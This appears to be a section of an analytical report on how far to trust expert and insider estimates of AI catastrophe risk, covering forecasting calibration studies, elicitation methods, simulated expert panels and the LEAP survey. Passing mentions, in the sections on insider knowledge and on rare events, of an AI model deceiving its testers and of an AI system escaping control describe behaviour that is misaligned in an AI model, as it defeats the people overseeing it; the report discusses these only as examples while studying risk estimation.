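The best-known study of expert forecasting is Philip Tetlock's *Expert Political Judgment* (2005). He recruited some 280 economists, political scientists, journalists and intelligence analysts, who made about 28,000 predictions, according to Cato Unbound's *About this Issue* (2011). A typical question had three possible outcomes, such as a government gaining strength, holding its position or losing power at the next election. Collins explains in *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment* that participants divided ten points among the three. On average, they did barely better than someone who gives each outcome an equal chance.

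Tetlock said in Knowledge at Wharton's *Wharton's Philip Tetlock discusses his book, 'Expert Political Judgment'* that events experts felt 90% sure of happened about 70% of the time. LeCompte, in *Expert Political Judgment*, reports that experts who were more prominent in the media tended to be more overconfident, and The Scholar's Stage's *The Limits of Expertise* quotes Tetlock as finding experts in demand "more overconfident than their colleagues". Tetlock blames the way programmes choose their guests. A producer will usually choose an expert who confidently predicts a coup over one who thinks the status quo will probably continue.

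Tetlock's volunteers were anonymous, so the famous experts among them weren't performing for an audience, but they were still overconfident. A structured survey would therefore not remove overconfidence among famous AI researchers, although including lesser-known researchers would dilute its effect on the results.

This correction may not carry over to an AI leader who says 25%. Going from 90% to 70% shrinks the log odds to about 39% of their original size. The same shrinkage would raise 25% to 40% and a sceptic's 1% to 15%, and few people would accept overconfidence as a reason to raise both numbers. Tetlock's other findings suggest lowering such estimates. LeCompte reports that experts gave too much probability to change and to rare events, and according to The Jerusalem Post's *The problem with punditry*, some pundits put bleak scenarios at 70% when only 12% of them came about. But those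 were political and economic scenarios, whereas AI leaders are forecasting the effects of a technology they build, and they partly control what happens. Collins notes that the economist Bryan Caplan also thinks Tetlock was too hard on his experts, because Tetlock asked hard questions and left out easy ones that would have shown what they knew.

Prominence is not a sign of accuracy and may be a mild warning of overconfidence, but the study doesn't show how far to adjust a given p(doom). How the speaker reasons is a better clue. Tetlock's worst forecasters applied one big idea to everything and, in Cato Unbound's description, were more likely to say "moreover" than "however". When events proved them wrong, they changed their minds only 19% as much as probability theory required, compared with 59% for the better group. A transcript often shows whether a speaker can name evidence against their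 own view. Transcripts from different years may show whether their estimate has changed, though an unchanged estimate could also be right.

### Finance chiefs

In *Managerial Miscalibration*, Ben-David, Graham and Harvey studied senior finance executives, who, unlike Tetlock's volunteers, help run companies. Over ten years they collected more than 13,300 of the executives' forecasts of stock market returns, each with a range that the executive thought had an 80% chance of containing the result. The ranges contained it only 36% of the time. If returns follow a bell curve and the ranges were centred correctly, the ranges should have been nearly three times as wide.

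*The Persistence of Miscalibration* (Boutros, Ben-David and colleagues, 2020), a follow-up with 14,800 forecasts, found no systematic optimism or pessimism in the executives' central forecasts. But the executives overestimated how much they knew, and their ranges were too narrow. After a result fell outside their range, they widened the next one by about 7.5 percentage points on average, Benefits Canada reports, but they would have needed to widen it by another 23.1 points to be well calibrated. Even the executives with the longest forecasting records never became well calibrated.

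According to CEPR's *Managers are miscalibrated*, the finance chiefs' ranges were also too narrow for their own firms' projects, which they knew better than the stock market. An AI leader's expertise in AI therefore may not prevent the same error. The finance chiefs could also check their forecasts within a year, unlike AI leaders estimating AI risk.

The result is a reason to distrust the precision of an AI leader's estimate, but not to move the estimate up or down. Stretching Amodei's 10% to 25% by the same factor in log odds gives about 4% to 46%. He never called it an 80% range, so this only illustrates the size of the effect. The comparison is also imperfect because the finance chiefs gave ranges for a quantity, while a p(doom) is the probability of a single event. Someone can be overconfident about next year's market and still give sensible odds on a yes-or-no question.

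### Who is asked, who answers and who gets quoted

A list of public estimates can mislead even if everyone on it says what they believe. Journalists mostly ask people who are famous or who have just said something alarming. Some of those people decline to give a number, and editors choose which of the remaining numbers to print.

Sceptics seem less likely to give a public number. LeCun prefers comparisons to percentages, and someone who thinks, like Gold, that the numbers are meaningless has no reason to supply one. Optimists can also be missing from the count. Axios reports that Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, told Lex Fridman's podcast that "the underlying risk is actually pretty high" but that people would probably rally to prevent a catastrophe. Fridman put his own p(doom) at about 10%, so a list of numerical estimates would include him but not Pichai.

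The invented figures below show how large the effect can be. Of 100 insiders, most think the risk is 1%, while others think it is 10% or 40%. When a journalist asks for a number, a fifth of those who think the risk is 1% give one, as do half of those at 10% and four fifths of those at 40%. Editors then favour the higher figures.

| Honest estimate | Insiders who hold it | Give a number | Get quoted |
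|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 60 | 12 | 3 |
| 10% | 30 | 15 | 5 |
| 40% | 10 | 8 | 8 |
| **Median** | **1%** | **10%** | **25%** |
| **Mean** | **7.6%** | **13.8%** | **23.3%** |

The median in this example rises from 1% to 25% even though nobody exaggerates. If worried employees kept quiet to protect their jobs, the published numbers would instead be too low. Nobody has measured which effect is stronger among AI insiders.

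A forecaster can reduce selection bias by choosing the people before looking for their numbers. Starting from a news story about a frightening estimate guarantees a selected sample. The forecaster could instead list the heads of the largest AI companies, search for a statement from each, and leave a blank for anyone who has never given a number. The blanks would at least show how much is missing.

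Resignations need the same care. Axios counted at least ten people who had quit the biggest AI companies over grave concerns about the technology. To learn about the risk from that count, a forecaster would need to know how many colleagues had the same information and stayed. In a July 2026 letter, more than 1,100 employees of leading AI companies, including OpenAI's chief scientist and founders of Anthropic, asked the US government to support tools for "deliberately pacing" AI development, according to *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026). The letter is a little more informative than the resignations because more people had to take a position. As with the 2023 extinction statement, though, readers can infer little from it about how high each signatory puts the risk.

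### What insiders know

The main reason to listen to AI leaders despite all this is that they have private information. They work with models before release, read internal test results and know what their companies plan to build next. If a leader's estimate is higher than an outside panel's, that information might explain the gap.

Private information would have to be strong to justify moving from 5% to 25%, which takes a likelihood ratio of more than six. Access to an unreleased model could easily be that informative about what AI will do next year. It is less informative about whether AI will kill more than 10% of people before 2100, which also depends on governments, competitors and systems not yet built. Some of the private information also reaches the panels, since LEAP's members include staff of the leading companies.

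Insiders deserve more weight when they describe what they saw than when they give only a number. An outsider can evaluate a claim like "Our latest model deceived its testers in this way", but can't tell whether a bare 25% is based on a secret test result or on published essays.

### What honesty costs

A statement is better evidence of belief if someone who didn't believe it would have to give up a lot to make it. Lichtenberg writes that Hinton left Google in 2023 so that he could speak freely about the risks, and few people give up a senior position for an opinion they don't hold. Signing a public letter along with hundreds of colleagues is weaker evidence because the signer gives up much less.

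When a speaker has an obvious interest, it can also help to check whether the statement goes against that interest. A company head who calls the product dangerous earns more credit for sincerity than one who calls it safe, at least if the warning really does hurt the business. By the same test, a campaigner against AI who gave a low p(doom) would be just as believable. But the test shows only whether people mean what they say, and many people have made large sacrifices for beliefs that turned out to be false.

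### Three cases from late 2026

Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI, resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 and accused the leading companies of "gambling with our lives". His post drew more than 100 million views. Jan Leike's very similar resignation post from OpenAI in 2024 drew 6.1 million, and Mrinank Sharma's from Anthropic in February 2026 about 1 million, by Lichtenberg's count. Public opinion had turned against data centres by the time Coxon posted, so he had a readier audience. His greater reach is not evidence that he was right. Lichtenberg cites Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein's work on "availability cascades", in which a claim seems more plausible because people keep encountering it, whether or not it is true.

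The simplest explanation for Coxon's post is that he meant it, since leaving a company usually means giving up a salary and some unvested shares. If he had invented details, his former colleagues would have had every reason to contradict him, but two Anthropic safety researchers, Samuel Marks and Joe Benton, echoed his account, and Benton called it "broadly accurate". Colleagues at the same company are hardly independent witnesses, however. He might also have wanted fame or a new career as a campaigner, and what he does next will be some evidence on that. The news reports include no probability estimate from him.

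Hubinger gave his estimate of more than 10% in a post supporting Coxon. Axios reports that he also wrote that Anthropic had no plan for keeping superintelligence under human control, weeks before a share sale that could value the company at $2 trillion. This would be odd marketing, because a post designed to sell shares would be expected to pair the danger with a claim that the company is uniquely able to handle it. Defenders of the marketing theory can reply that fear makes the technology look powerful and frankness makes the company look trustworthy. But if they would also have called a reassuring post marketing, their theory fits either kind of post, and this one isn't evidence for it.

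Suppose, using invented numbers, that one in 50 people in Hubinger's position would publish such a post at such a time if they believed the risk was above 10%, but only one in 1,000 would if they privately put it at 2%. The likelihood ratio is 20, so a forecaster who had thought the two beliefs equally likely should now be about 95% sure that Hubinger believes the risk is above 10%.

Hubinger could be sincere and still be wrong. People who worry about AI are more likely to take jobs in alignment, so the head of an alignment team would probably be worried whether or not a catastrophe was coming. If the chance that he would be worried is 60% in a world heading for catastrophe and 40% in any other, the likelihood ratio is only 1.5. On these assumptions, a forecaster who started at 5% would move to about 7% if completely convinced that Hubinger was sincere and stay at 5% if they thought the post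 was pure marketing, a difference of about two percentage points.

Amodei has acted as well as spoken. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), he announced that Anthropic had delayed the main training run for its next model by at least six weeks, to January, to improve security and alignment. He said no incident had prompted the delay. The delay may be a costly signal, because a company that falls behind can lose customers and staff to its rivals.

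An insincere delay would attract attention but sacrifice little, and this one has some of those features. Smaller-scale research continued, and forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated in December that the pause would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. The pause could still be sincere, since a company head who thought the risk was serious but feared being overtaken by less careful competitors might choose this kind of short pause. One who put the risk at 1% might do the same to improve security or reputation. Because people with such different beliefs could have made the same decision, it hardly helps to tell whether Amodei's real estimate is 5% or 25%. A year's delay, with a rival about to take the lead, would be much harder to explain unless he thought the danger was large.

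## What structured elicitation does and how well calibrated its results are

The people who run a formal study can remove some of the pressures that turned the imaginary podcast researcher's 6% into "maybe 10%", and they can test how well she forecasts, though filling in a form wouldn't make her better at it. The main procedures are Delphi, the IDEA protocol and Cooke's classical model.

### Delphi

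Researchers at the RAND Corporation developed the Delphi method in the 1950s. Experts answer anonymously, in rounds, with feedback between them. Lorenz and Fritz explain in *Scalable Delphi* (2026) that every expert starts from the same briefing and gives written reasons. The facilitator's summary includes the reasoning of experts whose answers are far from the middle, and the rounds continue until the answers settle.

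Experts first answer alone, which keeps them from anchoring on one another's numbers. Anonymity lets a junior researcher contradict a Turing Award winner without repercussions, and lets experts change their minds without admitting it publicly. Written reasons let an expert share something the others may not know.

Feedback brings back some of the anchoring, because everyone has seen the group's median. Suppose five experts answer the target question with 1%, 2%, 3%, 10% and 30%. After seeing the median of 3%, they move to 2%, 3%, 3%, 5% and 10%. The median hasn't changed, but the mean has halved from 9.2% to 4.6%, even if they learned nothing except what the others thought. Agreement in the last round is therefore weak evidence of accuracy, and the first-round answers are worth checking too.

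Delphi is also slow. A three-round study typically takes three to four months, according to Lorenz and Fritz, and a risk assessment of five US nuclear plants took several hundred experts and several years. Some experts also drop out. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, 214 of the 272 experts completed all three rounds. If the experts who drop out tend to disagree with the majority, the final round will exaggerate agreement.

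### IDEA and the four-step question

*Weighting and aggregating expert ecological judgments* (Hemming, Hanea and colleagues, 2020) describes the IDEA protocol, short for "Investigate, Discuss, Estimate, Aggregate". Experts study the problem and make a private estimate, then see one another's answers and discuss them. Each expert then makes a second private estimate, and the organisers combine these second estimates, usually with equal weights.

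The discussion lets experts share evidence and find out whether they have read the question differently, which even specialists can miss. They don't have to agree. *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (Murray, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) describes a pilot study of AI and malware in which two experts' answers had to be dropped because later conversations showed they had misread the question. A discussion round might also have caught LEAP's confusing question about rapid AI progress before hundreds of people answered it.

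For quantities, IDEA studies often ask each question in four steps:

1. Realistically, what is the lowest plausible value?
2. What is the highest plausible value?
3. What is your best estimate?
4. How confident are you that the true value lies between your lowest and highest?

The main aim here is to reduce overconfidence. Experts must consider both extremes before giving a best estimate, and they choose their own level of confidence. Hemming and colleagues cite evidence that this produces less overconfident ranges than asking for fixed percentiles, as the survey of finance chiefs did.

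Organisers then have to convert everyone's ranges to the same confidence level. Suppose an expert's best estimate is 20 serious AI incidents next year, and she is 60% confident that the number will fall between 10 and 30. One simple method multiplies the distance from her best estimate to each end of the range by 90/60, which gives a 90% range of 5 to 35.

The format suits a count of incidents better than the target question. An expert could say that the probability of mass death is between 1% and 20%, but nobody could check whether her confidence in that range was justified, because the true probability of a one-off event can't be observed. The range would still show how firmly she holds her best estimate, whereas Amodei gave his 25% without a range.

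Hemming and colleagues put the useful size of a panel at 5 to 12 people, with diminishing returns after that. One person sometimes beats the group, but age, experience and peers' opinions rarely identify that person in advance.

### Cooke's classical model

Roger Cooke, a mathematician who worked at Delft, proposed testing the experts instead. In his classical model, they answer the questions of interest and also a set of seed questions, whose answers the organisers know or will soon know. The organisers score the experts on the seed questions before using their other answers. For one seed question in a study of food poisoning, experts were given the number of ground beef samples that inspectors had tested for *Salmonella* in 2016 and estimated how many were positive.

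Experts give a 5th, a 50th and a 95th percentile for every question. These three numbers divide the possible answers into four intervals. If an expert is well calibrated, the true answers should fall into the intervals in the proportions p = (0.05, 0.45, 0.45, 0.05). Call the observed proportions s and the number of seed questions N. The calibration score is then:

> I(s, p) = Σ s ln(s/p)
>
> Score = the chance that a chi-squared variable with 3 degrees of freedom exceeds 2N·I(s, p)

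The quantity I measures how far the observed proportions are from the expected ones. It is zero if they match, and an empty interval adds nothing to the sum. The chi-squared distribution converts I into the expert's score, which is the approximate probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would do at least this badly by luck, so a higher score is better.

Take an expert with 10 seed questions. Three true answers fall below her 5th percentile, three fall above her 95th, and two fall into each of the middle intervals. So s = (0.3, 0.2, 0.2, 0.3), and:

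> I = 2 × 0.3 × ln(0.3/0.05) + 2 × 0.2 × ln(0.2/0.45) = 1.075 − 0.324 = 0.751

Then 2N·I is about 15.0, and the score is about 0.002. Her 90% ranges missed six answers out of ten, and luck is a very poor explanation for that. Other results for 10 questions come out as follows:

| Below 5th | 5th to 50th | 50th to 95th | Above 95th | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 0.002 |
| 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 0.10 |
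| 0 | 5 | 5 | 0 | 0.55 |
| 1 | 4 | 4 | 1 | 0.83 |

Studies usually treat a score below 0.05 as a failure. This test is lenient with 10 questions, because an expert can pass even when four of the ten answers fall outside their 90% ranges.

An expert could also pass by giving very wide ranges, so Cooke added an information score, which is higher when the percentiles are closer together. The organisers multiply the two scores to get each expert's weight, and usually give no weight to anyone below a cut-off for calibration.

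These weights can be extremely unequal. Suppose one expert has a calibration score of 0.55 and an information score of 0.8, and answers the target question with 2%. Another has scores of 0.002 and 1.6, and answers 25%. The first gets more than 99% of the weight, so the combined estimate is 2.2%, compared with 13.5% under equal weights. If the experts swapped scores, the combined estimate would be almost 25%. So the choice of seed questions could affect the result more than what the experts know about AI.

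### How experts and panels have scored

*Expert elicitation* (Colson and Cooke, 2018) reviewed 33 studies that used the classical model between 2006 and March 2015. Fewer than a third of the individual experts were statistically accurate, Cooke's term for well calibrated. *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting* (Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi, 2020) extended the data to 49 studies, in which 530 specialists answered questions from their own fields. About three quarters of them failed the test of statistical accuracy at the 5% level.

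Panels did much better than their members. *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment* (Colson and Cooke, 2017) lists the scores for each of the 33 studies. When every expert had equal weight, the combined panel passed in 32.

This can happen because overconfident experts often disagree. If one expert's 90% range is 0 to 1 and another's is 10 to 11, giving half the probability to each produces a forecast that covers both. It is far less confident than either of them. (Averaging the end points would instead give a range of 5 to 6, where neither expert expects the answer to be.)

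A single expert is usually overconfident, and combining several experts' ranges corrects much of the error, even when no one knows which expert is best. This is the most useful result in these studies for someone choosing between a panel and one famous speaker. But it doesn't apply directly to the median of an AI panel, because that median is taken from single probabilities rather than ranges.

Performance weights, which are based on experts' answers to seed questions, had higher combined scores than equal weights in 32 of the 33 studies. The combined score, which is calibration multiplied by information, was typically about 3.4 times as high. But Colson and Cooke calculated those scores on the same seed questions they used to set the weights. A fairer test uses about 80% of the seed questions to set the weights and the rest to score the panel. On that test, performance weights still scored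 higher in 26 of the 33 studies, and in 42 of the 49 in the later update, where their scores were typically about 1.6 times as high.

All of that remaining advantage came from narrower ranges. In the update, calibration scores on the held-back questions averaged 0.43 with performance weights and 0.54 with equal weights. A perfectly calibrated forecaster would average 0.5. In the earlier studies, performance weights scored about three quarters as high as equal weights on calibration but had twice the information, which roughly corresponds to ranges half as wide. Performance weighting therefore gives narrower ranges but slightly worse calibration.

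### Critics of performance weighting

Clemen was the first to ask whether the advantage would hold on new questions. As Colson and Cooke recount, he removed one seed question at a time, recalculated the weights and predicted the missing answer. Performance weights did better in 9 of 14 studies, which could easily be due to chance. Using the same approach, Lin and Cheng found a significant advantage in an analysis of 28 studies, but no significant advantage in a later analysis of 40.

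Cooke replies that removing one question at a time is unfair to performance weights. Suppose one expert says a coin has an 80% chance of landing heads and another says 20%. After five heads and five tails, they deserve equal weight, and their combined forecast for heads is 50%. If we remove one tail, the first expert gets four times the second's weight, and the combined forecast gives 68% to heads and only 32% to the tail we removed. If we remove a head instead, the forecast gives heads only 32%.

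The example shows that the bias exists, but not how much of the critics' result it explains. Cooke also invented the method and co-wrote all three of these reviews. Hemming and colleagues, who applied the classical model to 13 questions about the Great Barrier Reef, found that performance weights can help, but that nobody can guarantee in advance that they will. They think the main benefit of seed questions is that organisers can check which way of combining the answers works best.

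An expert may also do well on 10 seed questions by luck. Cooke and colleagues tested this by shuffling the answers among the members of each panel 1,000 times, to see how much the experts would differ through luck alone. If luck explained all the differences, the real panel's average calibration score should have beaten 95% of the shuffled versions in two or three of the 49 studies, but it did so in 20. They estimate that luck may be enough to explain the differences in about a fifth of panels.

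Even when experts really differ, individual weights can be unstable. One study of ice sheets had 20 experts and 16 seed questions. When Cooke and colleagues set the weights using different groups of 13 questions, eight experts received some weight at least once. For seven of those eight, the weight ranged from zero to 100%, depending on which three questions were left out.

### Asking for a range even when one number will do

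The true answer to the *Salmonella* question was 200. The average of the 48 experts' medians was 533, while the median of their combined ranges was close to 200. Cooke and colleagues found the same pattern across 570 forecasts. The error from averaging medians was typically 1.46 times that from combining the ranges with equal weights, and 1.65 times that from combining them with performance weights. An interviewer or survey designer who asks each expert for only one number loses the benefit of combining ranges.

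Cooke and colleagues advise against estimating uncertainty by sending a questionnaire to many experts and hoping that enough reply. "Expert surveys should be sharply distinguished from structured expert judgment," they write. By that standard, Grace's survey of AI researchers is only a survey, so the results from the 49 studies aren't evidence that its estimates are well calibrated. LEAP is closer to the classical model, because its near-term questions could serve as seed questions once enough of them have resolved.

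### Forecasting tournaments

Cooke, writing in Resources, distinguishes two kinds of research on expert judgment. Scientists and engineers usually have about ten specialists estimate quantities, while psychologists usually ask for the probabilities of events in the news. The best-known work of the second kind is Tetlock's Good Judgment Project, which won a five-year tournament sponsored by IARPA. The project drew on more than 3,000 forecasters and selected the top 2% as superforecasters.

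Barbara Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues used the project to test what makes forecasters more accurate. Training in probability helped, including learning to ask how often similar events have happened before. So did working in teams, where members could question one another's reasons, and grouping the best forecasters in elite teams. The researchers improved the results further by giving more weight to people with good records when combining forecasts.

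Cooke dislikes the Brier score, which the tournament used, because it mixes calibration with information. A forecaster who gives a coin a 50% chance of heads on every toss gets the same score whether it lands heads 50 or 100 times in 100, although the second result would make her forecast look absurd. He still thinks both halves of the field support measuring people's accuracy and relying more on those who do well.

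### Rare and distant events

Almost all of this evidence concerns quantities that somebody could soon measure or events with near deadlines, unlike the target question. Hemming and colleagues point out that good seed questions should draw on the same knowledge as the question of interest. Such questions are much easier to write for ground beef than for AI catastrophe. Organisers could ask about test scores, security incidents or new laws, but an expert might predict all of these well and still misjudge whether governments could contain an AI system that had escaped control.

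Small probabilities are also very hard to score. Suppose an expert gives a probability of 0.1% to each of 10 unrelated disasters, and none of them happens. The chance of seeing no disasters is 99% if she is right and 90% if the true risk is ten times as high, so the likelihood ratio is only 1.1. With 100 disasters and no occurrences, it would be only about 2.5. Reaching a ratio of 20 would take more than 300 questions, and the 33 studies in Colson and Cooke's review had between 7 and 17 each.

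It is easier to distinguish 2% from 10%, the panel's two medians for the target question. If none of the events happened, about 35 independent questions would be enough for a likelihood ratio of 20 in favor of 2%. Most studies ask fewer questions than that, and there aren't 35 independent events that resemble an AI catastrophe.

Cooke's percentiles don't solve this problem. An organiser could turn the target question into a quantity by asking what share of people AI will kill in the worst five-year period before 2100. An expert's 95th percentile would then show whether she thinks the chance of a share above 10% is more than 5%. But experts who put that chance at 4% and at 0.01% would both have a 95th percentile below 10%, and even a perfect record on seed questions would give little reason to believe one over the other.

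### Breaking an AI risk into steps

Some researchers try to make such questions easier by dividing a disaster into parts that experts can judge. In *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) describe an approach developed at SaferAI, an AI risk management group. For a cyberattack, they separately estimate how many groups would attack, how often each would try, how likely an attempt is to succeed, and how much damage a success would do.

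In a hypothetical example, if 100 groups each made 20 attempts a year, with a 5% chance of success and $200,000 in damage per success, expected losses would be $20 million a year. If AI raised the attempts to 30 per group and the chance of success to 6%, expected losses would rise to $36 million. Someone who disagreed with the total could see which of the four estimates to dispute, which isn't possible when p(doom) is given as a single number.

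Experts first consider the attack without AI. Then, using the IDEA protocol, they estimate how each part of the attack would change if the attackers had an AI system that could solve a particular test problem. They also get forecasting advice and calibration exercises, and superforecasters question their reasoning during the discussion.

The malware pilot by Murray and colleagues covered only one step. Experts had 15 minutes for each of five test problems. They started from a 25% chance that a criminal group could create working malware without AI. Their estimates rose to 30% to 35% for the AI models of early 2025, and to 40% to 65% for a model that could solve the hardest problems. Only seven of the 20 invited experts answered every question. They worked in two groups, and Lorenz and Fritz later found that the groups' estimates differed by an average of 16.6 percentage points. Both groups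 had received the same information, so much of the estimate depended on which experts were in each group.

A larger study, *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025), covered every part of a ransomware attack. The researchers approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine took part. For one scenario, each expert was to give up to 50 estimates, each with a range, a confidence level and reasons. Experts disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers, than about probabilities. One gave a figure that was a third of the no-AI baseline, apparently having overlooked that baseline. Another gave the same answer for every level of AI ability. The researchers advise against using their exact numbers for decisions yet.

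Such models can also introduce errors when they combine the experts' answers. If three probabilities in a chain are each a quarter too high, their product is almost twice what it should be. The steps may also depend on one another, since an AI system that is good at writing malware is probably good at hiding it. If three steps each have a 50% chance of success, all three succeed 12.5% of the time if they are independent and 50% of the time if they always succeed or fail together. SaferAI's experts reduce this problem by estimating each step on the assumption that the previous one succeeded, but the model still leaves out some connections, such as more groups attacking when success becomes more likely.

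Risk models that omit scenarios tend to underestimate the total risk. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop of 22 experts, who noted that many models may give only a lower bound because they cover a fraction of the possible scenarios. Breaking an attack into finer steps makes each step easier to judge but can leave out more of the routes by which the attack might succeed.

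Since nobody can check a whole model against a catastrophe that hasn't happened, Jackson and colleagues suggest checking the parts. In one kind of experiment, novices attempt a hacking task with or without an AI system, and researchers can compare the difference between the groups with what experts predicted. The same approach could test some early steps towards the target event, but not the later ones. SaferAI's published models cover cyberattacks, measure damage in dollars and leave extreme losses to be treated separately, so they don't give a probability for the target question.

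### Panels simulated by language models

Researchers have tried replacing human experts with language models because qualified people are scarce and expensive. Murray and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 five expert roles and asked it the ransomware questions. Its probabilities were within 6% of the human experts' on average, but its estimates of quantities were up to 70% lower. It also sometimes predicted that a more capable AI would help attackers less, which makes no sense when the more capable system can do everything the other can.

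Lorenz and Fritz tested simulated panels on questions with known answers. They hid an AI agent's score on a cybersecurity test and asked the panel to estimate it from other agents' scores. Panels of two leading models from 2025 were off by about 4.5 to 6 percentage points on average, and their estimates correlated with the true scores at 0.91 to 0.98. When the researchers hid the names of the agents and the test, most of that accuracy disappeared. The simulated experts' plausible ranges contained the true score in only 39% to 80% of cases, depending on the test.

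They also repeated the malware pilot. GPT-5.1's answers differed from those of one human group by 5 points on average, much less than the two human groups differed from each other. But all the panels had the same 25% starting point, which would draw their answers together. The agreement was worse on sea-level rise. The simulated panels' median estimate of the contribution from ice sheets in 2050 under a high-warming scenario was about 65 millimetres, compared with 120 for the human experts.

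Simulated experts are easy to question again, whereas a human panel would have to reconvene, and this helped Lorenz and Fritz find one mistake. The simulated experts had given strangely low estimates of ransom payments. Their written reasoning showed that most had multiplied the typical payment by the chance that a victim pays, when the question asked only for the payment. Lorenz and Fritz reworded the question, ran it again and got answers much closer to those of the human experts.

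However, five roles played by one model are much less diverse than five people. In the ransomware study, different roles on the same model differed by 2.4 percentage points in the first round and by only 0.5 after feedback. The same role on different models differed by 4.8 points in the first round and 4.4 after feedback. Anyone using a simulated panel should therefore vary the model before adding roles, and look at how much the estimates differed before feedback.

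*A Framework for Using and Evaluating LLMs as Surrogate Experts* (2026) reports less encouraging results. Models that played security experts in a survey gave inconsistent answers when asked again, seldom agreed with one another and bore little resemblance to the human experts. The paper recommends using simulated experts to explore a subject and suggest hypotheses, but not to replace people's judgments.

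For AI catastrophe, Jackson and colleagues also worry about circularity, because the systems estimating the danger are closely related to the systems that might cause it. A simpler problem is that models' answers vary much less than researchers' answers. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) compared the answers of more than 200 models with those of the researchers who had answered the same question in Grace's survey. The models' mean was 10.2%, and the middle 90% of their answers fell between 3.5% and 15.8%, versus 0% to 70% for the researchers. Newer models agreed with one another even more closely.

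That agreement is poor evidence that 10% is right. Language models learn from overlapping collections of text, which probably include many articles repeating Amodei's and Hinton's figures, so hundreds of models may amount to little more than one source. A forecaster who has already taken AI leaders' public statements into account should barely change their estimate on learning that a chatbot gives a similar figure.

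## What the AI surveys and panels asked and what they found

Language models' estimates may cluster around 10%, but published medians from human respondents for various AI disasters range from 0.08% to 70%. The medians vary mainly because researchers have asked different kinds of people about different events with different deadlines.

The studies also vary in how structured they are, which this report grades as low, medium or high. Structure is low if people fill in a questionnaire once, medium if they give reasons and answer in several rounds or over several years, and high if they argue with one another about a fixed event and deadline before settling on an answer. The grade covers only the procedure, so a carefully run study can still be about an event that is of little use to the forecaster.

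### LEAP's 2026 survey

The latest LEAP survey on catastrophe is Wave 9. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* describes Wave 10, which covered benefits such as longer lives and fewer deaths from disease.

In Wave 9, members estimated the chance of the catastrophe in the target question for three deadlines and two scenarios, counting deaths among people who were alive when the five years began. In the slow scenario, AI is only a capable assistant to human workers in 2030. In the rapid scenario, it matches or surpasses the best humans at cognitive and physical tasks. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) also gives the experts' median estimates without a scenario.

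| Median expert | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow progress | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid progress | 1% | 5% | 10% |
| No scenario | 0.3% | 2% | 5% |

The 5% in the last row is the panel's direct answer to the target question. It replaces the rough 6% from averaging the slow and rapid medians.

Each figure is the median of a separate list of answers, and together they are not consistent with one person's beliefs. If progress could only be slow or rapid, the 2100 column would imply a 37.5% chance of rapid progress, because 2% plus 0.375 times the 8-point difference is 5%. The other two columns would imply about 25%, but one person would have to use the same chance for all three deadlines. The scenarios in between, which this calculation ignores, may explain some of the mismatch, but it is still safer to use the 5% than to recalculate it from the figures for each scenario.

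A forecaster who disagrees with the panel about the pace of AI can reweight the scenario medians. Someone who thought rapid progress 70% likely and slow progress 30% likely would get 7.6%. The panel seems to expect a slower pace. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that, in the previous wave, the median expert saw an 80% chance that most panellists would agree before 2100 that artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists. It defined AGI as a system that beats a very good professional at nearly all non-physical work, at no more than five times the cost. The median arrival date, assuming AGI does arrive, was 2050. That implies about a 40% chance by 2050 (half of 80%), so the risk estimates for the next few decades are probably low partly because panellists doubt that such systems will exist by then.

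The three deadlines also show that the panel and the insiders disagree most about the near term, so a forecaster who looks only at the figures for 2100 would miss most of the disagreement. Amodei's 25%, translated to about 8% on the target question, is not far from the panel's 5%, and moving from one to the other takes a likelihood ratio of only 1.7. If the panel's risk builds up evenly between 2030 and 2050, it reaches about 0.8% by 2036. Hubinger put extinction within a decade, a narrower event, at over 10%, and moving from 0.8% to 10% takes a likelihood ratio of about 14. Musk's timeframe of five to ten years conflicts with the panel's figures in a similar way.

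Members also estimated the risk of an equally deadly catastrophe from any cause. The median for 2100 was 15% with rapid AI progress and 10% with no scenario. Subtracting the AI medians leaves about 5% for everything else in both cases, so the experts don't seem to have raised every kind of risk when they imagined faster AI. (Subtracting medians is crude, but the institute also calculated each member's own ratio. In the rapid scenario, the median expert attributed about two thirds of the total risk to AI, compared with roughly 30% in the slow one.)

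The written reasons reveal an ambiguity, shared by the target question, about when a catastrophe counts as caused by AI. Some members thought AI was becoming so entangled with other dangers that a catastrophe without it was hard to imagine, while others treated the main non-AI dangers as separate. If a terrorist group uses a chatbot to help design a virus, the first kind of forecaster may attribute the deaths to AI and the second may not, even though both are answering the same question.

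Optimists and pessimists agreed that faster progress raises the risk because it leaves less time for governments and society to adapt. They disagreed about whether a disaster would ever reach 10% of the world's population. Some expected smaller disasters to prompt protective laws first. The median expert gave a 50% chance that the US, the UK or the EU would restrict the initial release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030.

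Two days after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models. The Forecasting Research Institute did not count this, because Anthropic had already released the models. A precise definition prevents arguments about whether an event happened, but it can exclude cases that many people would have counted.

LEAP gets a medium grade. Members write out their reasons, and *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) includes the full survey questions and describes how the institute pools the answers. Because the same people answer year after year, the institute can track how individuals change their minds, an advantage that *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) notes. For instance, 264 experts and superforecasters twice rated how much AI would matter by 2040, on a ten-level scale where electricity is an 8 and the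 rise of humans is a 10. In nine months the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. In a survey with new participants each time, a shift that small might come entirely from who replied.

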